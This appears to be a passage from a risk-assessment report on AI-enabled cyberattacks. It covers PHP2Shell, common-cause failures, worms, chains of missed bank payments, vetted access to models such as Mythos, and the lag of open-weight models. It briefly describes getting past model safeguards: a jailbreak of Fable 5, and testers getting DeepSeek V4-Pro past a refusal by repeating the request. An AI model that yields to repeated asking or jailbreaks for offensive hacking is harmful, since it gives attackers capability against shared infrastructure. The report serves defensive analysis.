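Other claims support the same conclusion but are less detailed. TeamT5, the Taiwanese firm that reported the doubling of attacks by Chinese state hackers, says the increase followed the hackers' use of AI for routine tasks and for writing malicious software, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). Anthropic's later threat report found that humans often oversaw operations rather than carrying them out themselves, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That report included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than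 20 organisations, according to CyberScoop.

Anthropic, Google and Palo Alto Networks all sell AI or security products, so they have some interest in making the threat sound serious. They also published facts that make it look less serious, such as login details the AI made up and exploits that failed, which makes their reports more credible. All the news coverage of exploit_agent draws on Google's report, so an assessor should count the report and its coverage as a single piece of evidence.

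### What incident reports cannot show

An assessor needs to decide what counts as an attack before estimating how many there will be. The DeepSeek agent located 25,209 systems, probed about 40 and tried to break into three of those. Depending on the definition, that is three attacks or more than 25,000. A report that attacks have doubled could mean twice as many break-ins or only twice as much scanning.

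Reports also miss attacks that nobody detected. Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operators had left exposed. Palo Alto Networks found the DeepSeek campaign because the agent accidentally opened the hacker's own files to the internet while carrying out a command. More careful attackers would not appear in either report, and they may well be more successful. Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. Hultquist's informed guess is that for every zero-day Google can trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

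Even when investigators find an attack, they may not know whether AI was involved. TeamT5 could not always identify the model that the Chinese groups used. In August 2026, the US government disclosed attacks on the Justice Department, the Federal Reserve, NASA and the Senate, but did not say whether the attackers had used AI, according to the Center for AI Safety. In the DeepSeek case, investigators even had access to the hacker's own server. They classed the successful attacks as manual, yet they found signs that the hacker had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in folders for developing exploits. The hacker had turned off the storage of responses, so nobody outside OpenAI can easily tell how much the tool helped.

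The hardest thing to establish is how many attacks would have happened without AI. Suppose a country records 100 attacks one year and 200 the next, and 150 of the 200 involved AI. If attacks would have grown to 120 without AI, then AI added 80. This is fewer than the 150 that involved AI because some of those attackers would have gone ahead anyway. The increase of 100 is a better starting point, but it includes any growth that would have happened without AI.

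Google's count of exploited zero-days has the same problem. Otto reports that it reached 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The rise is consistent with AI speeding up attacks, but one month's count could be a fluke, better detection could explain part of the rise, and the count doesn't show how many of the attackers used AI.

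Comparing the same attackers before and after they adopt AI gives a better estimate. The Seoul gang's monthly number of victims rose roughly fifteenfold once it relied heavily on AI. Some of that rise may come from practice or easier targets, and police publicise the busiest gangs, so fifteenfold is probably too high for a typical attacker. The doubling TeamT5 reported covers many groups, but those groups had skilled staff and may have received new orders from their government. An assessor could reasonably multiply the number of attacks by two to ten, but only for the share of attackers who have adopted AI. If half of all attackers adopt AI and run five times as many attacks, the total triples.

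## Finding failures that hit many organisations at once

A count of attacks doesn't show how many organisations a single attack can reach. A *common-cause failure* is one in which many organisations fail together because they share a component, a supplier or a flaw. Power stations face the same problem, since two backup pumps are little better than one if both depend on the same cable.

### The same average, very different years

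If each of the thousand hauliers that share Tarn's portal has an independent 1% risk of a break-in each year, the average is ten victims a year. A 1% annual risk of one shared flaw that hits all thousand gives the same average. When the break-ins are independent, the number of victims is between 4 and 16 in about 96 years out of 100, and it passes 20 in fewer than 2 years out of 1,000.

The table compares this with the shared flaw.

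| | Independent break-ins | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average victims per year | 10 | 10 |
| Victims in most years | 4 to 16 | 0 |
| Chance of ten years with no victims | Almost zero | About 90% |
| Victims in a very bad year | About 20 | 1,000 |

As the third row shows, hauliers with the shared flaw would usually go a whole decade without an incident, so their lack of past losses would be poor evidence that they were safe.

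Real attacks seldom work on everybody. A rough estimate of the damage from one shared flaw is:

organisations that fail together = organisations that share the component × share whose set-up the attack works on × share of those still unpatched

If the attack works on 40% of the hauliers' servers, and half of those servers have the patch, 200 hauliers fail. That is far fewer than 1,000, but ten times as many as in a very bad year of independent break-ins.

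### What organisations share

The hauliers could each run their own copy of the portal, or they could all log in to one copy that the supplier hosts. If they run their own, attackers have to break into every copy separately, and some copies will differ from the rest. If the supplier hosts it, a single break-in is enough to hit them all, but a supplier can afford better security than Tarn can. If hosting cut the yearly chance of a break-in from 1% to 0.2%, the average number of victims each year would fall from ten to two, but all 1,000 hauliers would fail together about once in 500 years.

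| Shared point | How the failure spreads | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Software component | Attackers use one flaw against many copies | Copies differ, and some owners patch in time |
| Cloud provider | One outage stops every customer | Some customers have a second provider |
| Supplier with access to its customers' systems | Attackers break into the supplier and use its access | Customers restrict what the supplier can reach |
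| Payment system | Payments stop for everyone who uses it | Other ways to pay, and loans to cover the gap |

An assessor can't always find these points by asking the organisations. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) reports a warning from the risk analysis firm CyberCube that many products contain the web language PHP and that their owners "may not even know it is there". CyberCube's database links PHP to more than 600 technologies. Attacks through suppliers also seem to be becoming more common. *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the share of organisations rated by Moody's that suffered an attack through a third party rose from 19% in 2020 to 39% in 2025.

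### Why help runs short

Over a century, both versions of the haulier example produce about 1,000 victims. As before, responders can restore ten companies a week. If the break-ins are spread out, each haulier loses about one week, for a total of 1,000 weeks. If all 1,000 happen at once, the last haulier waits 100 weeks, and the total is 50,500 weeks. In practice, responders would bring in colleagues from abroad, and many hauliers would rebuild their own systems or go bankrupt first. Even so, the same number of break-ins could do many times as much damage if they happened at once.

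Insurers face a similar problem. An insurer might charge each of 1,000 hauliers £1,200 a year and pay £100,000 for each break-in. It would collect £1.2 million and expect to pay out £1 million. With another £1 million in reserve, it could pay 22 claims in a year, which is nearly always enough when break-ins are independent. If attackers used the shared flaw to break into every haulier in the first year, claims would reach £100 million and the insurer could pay only about 2p in the pound. To guarantee full payment, it would have to hold enough capital for an event that may not happen in its managers' lifetimes. Howard reports that the ratings agency AM Best thinks this danger has made insurers reluctant to take on much more cyber risk.

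In an emergency, organisations often rely on others that still have spare capacity. If ten of 1,000 hauliers stop, supermarkets can hire lorries from the other 990. If all 1,000 stop, there may be no lorries to hire, even for a supermarket that has a contract with a second haulier.

### PHP2Shell: discovery

The best recent test of these ideas is PHP2Shell, two flaws in PHP that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known.

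The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer found the first signs of one flaw in 2024, two years before the emergency, while fixing a different problem found by an outside audit. If a request used up PHP's memory allowance at the wrong moment, PHP could later treat half-finished data as valid. Nobody had a working attack, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking other people's software. The security team made decisions by consensus and could not agree on a fix, and the Foundation calls the resulting delay "a structural failure".

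AI-assisted auditing ended the delay. The security firm Calif began examining PHP on 30 July 2026 under an OpenAI programme. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the programme gives open-source projects access to restricted cyber models. On 11 August, a Calif researcher reported a way to run code on a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause.

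For at least one of the flaws, then, the audits mainly proved that attackers could exploit a weakness people already suspected. This matters for estimating risk because old software probably contains many other suspected weaknesses that nobody has had time to investigate. And since two teams found the same flaw at about the same time, a malicious third team might find it too.

### The leak

The Foundation and its partners kept the flaws secret for ten weeks while they prepared a fix and shared it early with some companies that distribute PHP. Such an agreement to stay silent until a set time is called an *embargo*.

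The embargo failed in its last two days. On 20 October the flaws' official reference numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes the Foundation's public statement that Calif had also "mistakenly published a video" of its attack working. Copies kept spreading after Calif deleted the original. The Foundation brought the release forward by a day, to 21 October. Early that morning Chainguard, one of the companies with advance access, published software that contained the fix, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting for the release. Chainguard's chief executive said reports of attacks justified the decision. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports are unconvincing.

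Embargoes are harder to keep when the affected software is widely shared. Protecting most of the web on the first day requires telling many companies in advance, and any of them might leak. If 50 companies know a secret and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

Someone may have known about the flaws even earlier. On 17 October, Amazon recorded an attempt to use them against one of its decoy servers (honeypots). *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's statement that it remains unclear how the attacker got the information. The attacker could have stolen it or found the flaw independently. Independent discovery would be more worrying, because better secrecy would not have prevented it.

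### Shutdowns before any confirmed break-in

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. The sites included Wikipedia and European government sites (Sellers, *NSA warns of critical website flaw*, 2026). Japanese banks and airlines also suspended services (Constantin, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*, 2026). Many operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to check that it had installed (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026).

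*PHP2Shell shutdowns test cyber policy triggers* (Cueto, 2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Marsh Re concluded that these precautionary outages, not break-ins, drove the early losses. PHP2Shell was therefore a modest common-cause failure, as well as a near miss for a larger one. Many organisations stopped working at once because they shared a component and received the same warning.

Each shutdown could still have been sensible. Suppose a haulier loses £2,000 for each day its portal is offline, and a break-in would cost it £100,000. It should shut down for the day if it thinks the chance of a break-in that day is above 2%. But this calculation leaves out the cost to supermarkets when every haulier shuts down at once. An assessor should include that cost, even in scenarios where the attackers fail.

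### How many attacks worked

After the release, organisations that observe internet traffic published very different numbers. These came mainly from honeypots and other sensors, except for Cloudflare's count and Dream's claim about its own investigation.

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Attempts across its network | Thousands in the 10 hours before the announcement, millions by the next morning |
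| Delft Threat Intelligence Lab | Attack requests recorded by 26 October | More than 50,000, from over 600 addresses |
| Adel Karimi of Perplexity | Working takeovers of honeypots | 35 |
| GreyNoise | Successful uses of the flaws by 29 October | At least 6 |
| Dream | Servers taken over in one campaign | 25, in four countries |

Dividing one of these numbers by another would not give a success rate, because each organisation watched different machines. Karimi also made his honeypots unusually easy to attack (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*), so his results show that the attack can work, but not that it works on ordinary servers.

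The most serious claim comes from a security company, Dream Research. Its *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes an apparently Chinese campaign against firewalls, the devices that control traffic into a network. Dream found that the attacker had installed Anthropic's Claude Code on the machines used for the attack, and found other signs of AI tools. Dream told Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, that the attacker needed a second flaw as well as PHP2Shell to take full control of a firewall. Dream sells security products, so independent confirmation would be useful. Another company, Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell but retracted the claim two days later.

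### What the near miss is evidence for

The two main explanations for why PHP2Shell did not become a mass attack are that defenders patched in time or that the flaws were too hard to exploit.

The unpatched servers favour the second explanation. The fixes cover only newer versions of PHP, which only about a third of identifiable installations run, according to figures that Hinton cites. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch. Attackers still had many targets, yet insurers had received few claims by early November. If the attack had been easy, those servers should have suffered a wave of break-ins whether or not everyone else had patched.

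There is also a good technical reason for it. Modern computers place a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory, so an attacker who wants to take control of a machine, not just crash it, has to work out where the data is. PHP also runs in many versions and set-ups, and an exploit built for one often fails on another. The insurer Coalition wrote in a blog post, which Hinton quotes, that "there's no single target that covers the fleet." German officials had expected attackers to move much faster than they did.

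Patching may still have helped. The biggest web hosts, which run a large share of the most valuable sites, received fixes early. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thinks this preparation probably prevented many break-ins, and also that the world got lucky. Harm may still appear after a quiet first fortnight, because attackers can sit inside a network before demanding money, and Coalition expects insurance claims to follow break-ins by weeks. On 3 December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking whether the security industry had faced a real emergency or had overreacted.

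AI could weaken the protection that comes from variety among servers. Coalition estimates that using the flaws to take control of a server takes weeks or months of work. The training company OffSec counters that researchers at the security firm Wiz used AI to do in a week what once took a top team months. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased exploit that works across several common set-ups. If a model can easily adapt an attack to each version, differences between servers will slow attackers down much less. This conclusion is based on laboratory work, and nobody had seen criminals use AI this way against PHP servers on a large scale.

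PHP2Shell is decent evidence that AI increases the number of serious flaws found each year, which would make mass attacks more likely. Suppose that researchers or attackers find five serious flaws a year in software as common as PHP, and that each has a 2% chance of leading to a mass attack. The yearly chance of at least one mass attack is then about 10%. If the number of flaws doubles and the 2% stays the same, the yearly chance rises to about 18%. But PHP2Shell provides little evidence about how likely each flaw is to lead to a mass attack, because it is only one case and attackers may do better with the next flaw. It also doesn't show how many dangerous flaws defenders will find and fix quietly.

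### Worms

A *worm* is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another without a person directing each step. If every infected computer infects one more every ten minutes, a single infection becomes 64 in an hour and more than 260,000 in three hours. Defenders then have little time to warn anyone, and a patch released hours later comes too late for most victims.

The main historical examples are the WannaCry ransomware attack and NotPetya, which spread seven weeks apart in 2017. NotPetya started with a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software, then destroyed data at international companies that had offices or customers in Ukraine. The White House estimated its damage at about $10 billion. Both attacks used a Windows exploit that America's National Security Agency had developed and failed to keep secret. Microsoft had released a patch about two months before WannaCry,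 but many organisations had not installed it.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), models how AI might make such attacks more common. It divides the risk into three parts: how many attackers can build a destructive worm, how many of those are willing to release one, and how much damage results. The researchers think the main obstacle is obtaining an "elite exploit", which must spread without anyone clicking on anything, give the attacker extensive control of each machine, and work against widely used software.

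Those conditions help to explain why PHP2Shell was less dangerous than its 70% figure suggested:

| Condition for a large worm | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|
| Spreads without a user's help | Yes, an attacker needs no login or click |
| Gives extensive control | Not by itself, since the attacker's code gets only the permissions of the PHP process |
| Works against widely used software | Partly, because PHP is everywhere but set-ups differ |

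Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased exploit that gives an attacker full control of the server. If that is true, these gaps are narrower than they looked in October.

AI most directly affects the first part of GovAI's model, capability. An elite exploit used to require expertise found in only a few state agencies. AI has much less effect on willingness. A worm is hard to confine to chosen targets and attracts the attention of powerful governments, and WannaCry earned its operators very little. A criminal who wants ransoms may prefer break-ins that are easier to control, even if they have a perfect exploit. Damage depends mostly on what organisations share and how quickly they recover, although AI might increase it by adapting a worm to more kinds of system.

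The researchers combined their model with historical cases and a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. They asked what would happen if elite exploits came within reach of many more attackers, and reached these estimates:

| If AI made the capability widely available | Respondents' estimate |
|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 | Median roughly tripled |
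| Total expected damage per year | Median rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |

Their overall conclusion is more cautious than the survey's. They think that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, it would plausibly add billions of dollars of damage a year. For comparison, AI would account for $10 billion if total expected damage doubled to $20 billion.

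The estimates assume that AI has removed the obstacle but do not show that it has. GPT-6 Astra failed every challenge in Irregular's hardest class, which is some evidence that the strongest exploits remain difficult, although those challenges don't directly test whether a model could build a worm. The researchers also stress that the sample was small and the evidence patchy. WannaCry and NotPetya relied on the same leaked exploit, so counting them as two independent events would exaggerate how often such worms occur.

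Even so, the three conditions give testers something specific to look for. A general score for hacking skill doesn't show whether an AI model can build an elite exploit, but a test designed around these conditions could. GovAI concludes that developers should run such tests and consider protective measures if a model succeeds.

### From a computer failure to missed payments

Banks owe one another money every day, so a technical failure at one can leave another short of cash even if both are solvent. Suppose that by the end of the day, bank A owes bank B £100 million, B owes bank C £100 million and C owes A £100 million. Each holds £20 million in cash and expects to use the incoming payment to make the outgoing one.

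Now an attack stops A from sending money, although it can still receive it.

| Payment due | Paid | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | £0 | £100 million |
| B to C | £20 million | £80 million |
| C to A | £40 million | £60 million |
| Total | £60 million | £240 million |

A £100 million failure has led to £240 million of missed payments, although nobody has permanently lost any money. A central bank that saw this in time could lend B £80 million. B could then pay C in full, C could pay A, and only the original £100 million would be late.

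Customers may make things worse. If Tarn's drivers can't tell whether their wages are late because of a hacker or a bankrupt bank, they may withdraw money from other banks too, especially ones that use the same technology supplier. Once customers have lost confidence, repairing the computers may not be enough to stop the withdrawals.

The Financial Stability Board's August letter to G20 ministers is about this kind of scenario. In it, Andrew Bailey ranked AI's effect on cyber risk as the most immediate threat to the global financial system, according to *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026). Firms' reliance on a few suppliers adds to the danger. If one supplier fails, its customers may have no alternative supplier, so the failure reaches institutions that have no direct dealings with one another. Bailey also warned that many countries have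 no system for managing how financial firms deploy advanced AI.

The initial failures may become more common. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation that supports cooperation among central banks, argues that frontier models reduce the expertise, time and resources that sophisticated attacks require. It also describes large benefits for defenders, including faster discovery of flaws and response to incidents. More attacks on banks would not necessarily lead to more financial crises, since most attacks fail or stay within one firm.

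Stanciuc considers it significant that the International Monetary Fund had issued a similar warning earlier in the year. The agreement offers some reassurance that the reasoning is sound, but it adds less evidence than it seems to, because these institutions consult many of the same people and study many of the same incidents. The clearest example in Bailey's letter, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, did not involve a bank.

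Observed events cover only the first part of the route, from a technical problem to unavailable services. In October, a flaw in shared software led Japanese banks to take services offline. The remaining steps, from unavailable services to a chain of missed payments and then to withdrawals from healthy banks, are still hypothetical for AI-assisted attacks. The Binance theft is some evidence against the most pessimistic version, because even a loss that large did not reach the exchange's customers. But Binance had large reserves, and its rivals quickly froze part of the stolen money. A payment system that every bank depends on might have no equivalent rival.

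The harm also depends heavily on whether a failure corrupts records or only makes them temporarily unavailable. If computers are switched off, banks still know who owes what, and a central bank can lend against those records until the systems return. If a worm like NotPetya destroys or alters the records, nobody can be sure which banks are solvent, so lending is riskier and customers have more reason to panic. An assessor should therefore model a two-day outage and a two-day loss of reliable records as separate scenarios, even if the same flaw could cause either.

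## Finding out who has the capability

A shared flaw does no harm until somebody finds it. Once an assessor knows which components many organisations depend on, the next step is to find out who has a model good enough to search them for flaws. Depending on who has such a model, the risk can become systemic in two opposite ways.

Under *concentration*, only a few companies and governments have the best models. They learn about flaws in everyone else's software first, and everyone else depends on their judgement, honesty and security. Under *diffusion*, people whom nobody can monitor have equally good models. For example, Tarn shares a portal with a thousand other hauliers. If the best models are concentrated, the portal's supplier needs an AI company's agreement to search it for flaws with one. Diffusion removes that restriction for both the supplier and criminal gangs.

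Reducing one danger often increases the other. When an AI company gives more organisations access to a model, it leaves out fewer defenders but also creates more accounts that could be stolen.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that AI could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and browser, nearly all of them without human steering. The old FFmpeg flaw was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's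 access to full control of the machine.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic reasoned that similar capabilities would soon reach people with no commitment to using them safely, so the most widely shared software needed repairs first. The first 50 or so partners were mostly American companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026).

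By 2 June those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says many of them worked in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the first group had barely covered. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also joined. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and feared that those companies might release the models without safeguards.

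Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing by the number of people affected is sensible when picking 200 organisations, but it would almost certainly exclude the supplier of the hauliers' portal, which has only a thousand customers, even though those customers' failure could interrupt a country's food deliveries. Anthropic thought that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the best tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing had reached one in a thousand. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), Anthropic declined to name the new members, so outsiders also can't check which sectors and countries were missing.

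### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI had begun vetting defenders two months before Glasswing (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI added higher tiers, and people who passed the strictest checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), Anthropic picked a small group, while OpenAI tried to reach many defenders and keep attackers out by checking identities. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) described the company's aim as "democratizing AI-powered defense".

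By the end of the year the programmes looked much more alike. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the three tiers that replaced the company's single list on 6 October. OpenAI calls its tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Defense Access, for organisations and individuals | Daybreak Blue, for organisations and individuals |
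| Authorised attacks, such as penetration tests | Red Team Access, for up to 75 people per organisation | Daybreak Red, for approved organisations |
| Narrowest access | Specialized Access, for up to 25 people per organisation that tests critical systems | GPT-6 Cyber, with separate approval on top of Daybreak Red |

Anthropic has become more open than OpenAI to individual researchers. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid account can apply to use Mythos 5.2 with fewer blocks on defensive work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Individuals who apply to OpenAI can get only Daybreak Blue, which keeps GPT-6.2 Astra's standard safeguards in place.

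### What anyone could use by December

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Glasswing began, and it did roughly as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's tests. By August, four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to take over, according to a joint assessment with AISI by CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI. Anthropic put its own Mythos-class model, Fable 5, on general sale on 9 June, a week after writing that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for such a release.

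The position in early December was roughly this:

| Model | Who can use it | Safeguards on cyber work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Ordinary customers | A weaker model answers risky requests |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ordinary customers | Blocks that Anthropic reduces for vetted users |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary customers | Standard safeguards, with fewer refusals for Daybreak Red |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations and individuals | Reduced according to tier |
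| GPT-6 Cyber | Separately approved organisations | Reduced |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anyone who downloads it | None that its developer can enforce |

A list of restricted models is therefore a poor guide to who has the capability. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long, multi-step attacks. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had given only to vetted users in September, scored 61.7%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5.1 and the publicly available Fable 5.1 are the same model, as with the 5.2 versions. Safeguards are most of what keeps the public from using the capability, so an assessor has to count people who can get around them as well as people with permission.

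Developers' own staff also belong on the list. Anthropic's partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies held models far more powerful than those on sale. Outsiders have not publicly tested these models, so an assessor can't say how much better they are at hacking. But an estimate that covers only products on sale leaves out the unreleased models that a rogue employee could misuse or a thief could steal.

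### The case for a head start

A single fix by the maker of a shared component can protect everyone who uses it, provided that the maker finds the flaw before an attacker does. Anthropic says Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time" before comparable models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that the partners used the time to search. They are weaker evidence of safety, because a flaw remains a risk until it is patched, and Anthropic says that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws are now the slow steps. Volunteers maintain much of the world's shared software and may not be able to handle a sudden increase in reports. In August Anthropic set aside $35 million in model credits to help with this work, but the credits pay for computing, not for maintainers' time.

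### Who decides, and who waits

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie accept that Anthropic seems to be trying to act responsibly. But they object that a private company decides which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first, while the people who would suffer from its mistakes have no say and the public can't check the decision. Anthropic reported that human reviewers agreed with 89% of the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model wrongly flagged sound code. The security company Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, public models. If those results are representative, restricting access to the model kept less capability from attackers than it appeared to.

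Schneier and Lie also argue that language models work best on software like the code they were trained on, such as browsers and popular open-source programs. They are probably worse at industrial controls, medical devices and regional banking software. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply what the model lacks, while the few defenders with the same knowledge had no access to it. Schneier and Lie therefore want funded access for academics and specialists, and independent audits of the companies' claims.

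Money also complicates the choice. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and security firms with access may build products that their rivals can't match. Selective access lets an AI company earn money from a model while limiting dangerous use. This gives the company an interest in continuing to decide who gets access, though it doesn't show that the safety reasons are insincere.

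The October tiers addressed some of these complaints by letting volunteer maintainers apply. Small companies still face obstacles, while a criminal can download Kimi K3.1 Pro without applying. Tarn's IT manager would need Red Team Access to run a penetration test on the company's own network, which requires a named testing team, background checks, proof of a security programme and more. In practice, Tarn would have to hire a testing firm, which needs Anthropic's separate approval before it can use the model for clients.

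### When a government controls access

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had seen a jailbreak. It had examined the technique and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

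Anthropic has an obvious interest in calling the danger small, and the government has not published enough detail about its side to settle the matter. The effect on users is clearer. Every defender who relied on those models lost access on the same evening, while attackers using other models were unaffected. This was a common-cause failure among defenders that occurred without a flaw in any software. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations first, with the government's approval, and the government still helps it review every application for Specialized Access.

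Countries without a leading AI company face this problem permanently. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that prices, safety rules, export controls or a change of ownership could interrupt Britain's access to foreign models. The most sensitive users would also have to show their source code to a foreign company. Tuncdogan thinks Britain can't afford to build everything itself. He suggests a British-run platform that sends routine work to the best commercial model and secret work to a model on local computers, and that can switch suppliers if one withdraws. China is less dependent because one of its security companies, 360, has reported progress with its own system.

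A government with early access could also keep the flaws it finds secret. Tuncdogan cites RAND research finding that zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. If few others have a comparable model, they are less likely to find the same flaw, so a spy agency has more reason not to disclose it. This is an inference from incentives, not a documented use of Mythos. Such secrecy can harm others, as it did when a leaked American exploit was used in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

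### A target for thieves

An unauthorised group was using Mythos Preview within weeks of its announcement. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group used information hackers had taken from another company, Mercor, to guess where the model was. The group had not used the model for attacks, but it still had access when the story appeared.

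Every new partner adds some risk of this kind, as with the embargo on the PHP flaws. At the same 1% chance of a leak per organisation, going from 50 to 200 organisations raises the chance of at least one leak from about 40% to 87%. Stolen access is less serious than the theft of the model or of a partner's findings, because the developer can close the account. A thief who copied the model's parameters could run the model indefinitely, and one who copied a partner's list of unfixed flaws would have a stock of zero-days without needing the model.

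### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI has measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models. In July 2026 it found a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The newer figure rests mainly on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

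DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model in the comparison, fits the headline figure less well. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking even when it was new. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it had few ranges, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

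Open models were much cheaper at advertised prices. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model occasionally refused a task, but AISI got it to comply by asking again.

CAISI also found GLM-5.2's hacking skill comparable to that of Opus 4.6. The research group Epoch AI later found a slightly longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier.

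The gap between Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, and the strongest American models depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so by that measure the lag was short. But it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained the ability to run its own code, while the strongest models did so for 20 flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap more to poor reliability over long operations than to a lack of knowledge.

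Moonshot's next model closed much of that gap. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences than the earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, while Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters in November. AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held". *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing and that each successful attack cost about $42.

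### From a lag to a preparation period

The lag gives defenders a rough deadline. To find out how much of it a particular organisation can use, an assessor subtracts the delays:

time to spare = lag − wait for access − time to find and fix the flaw − patch gap

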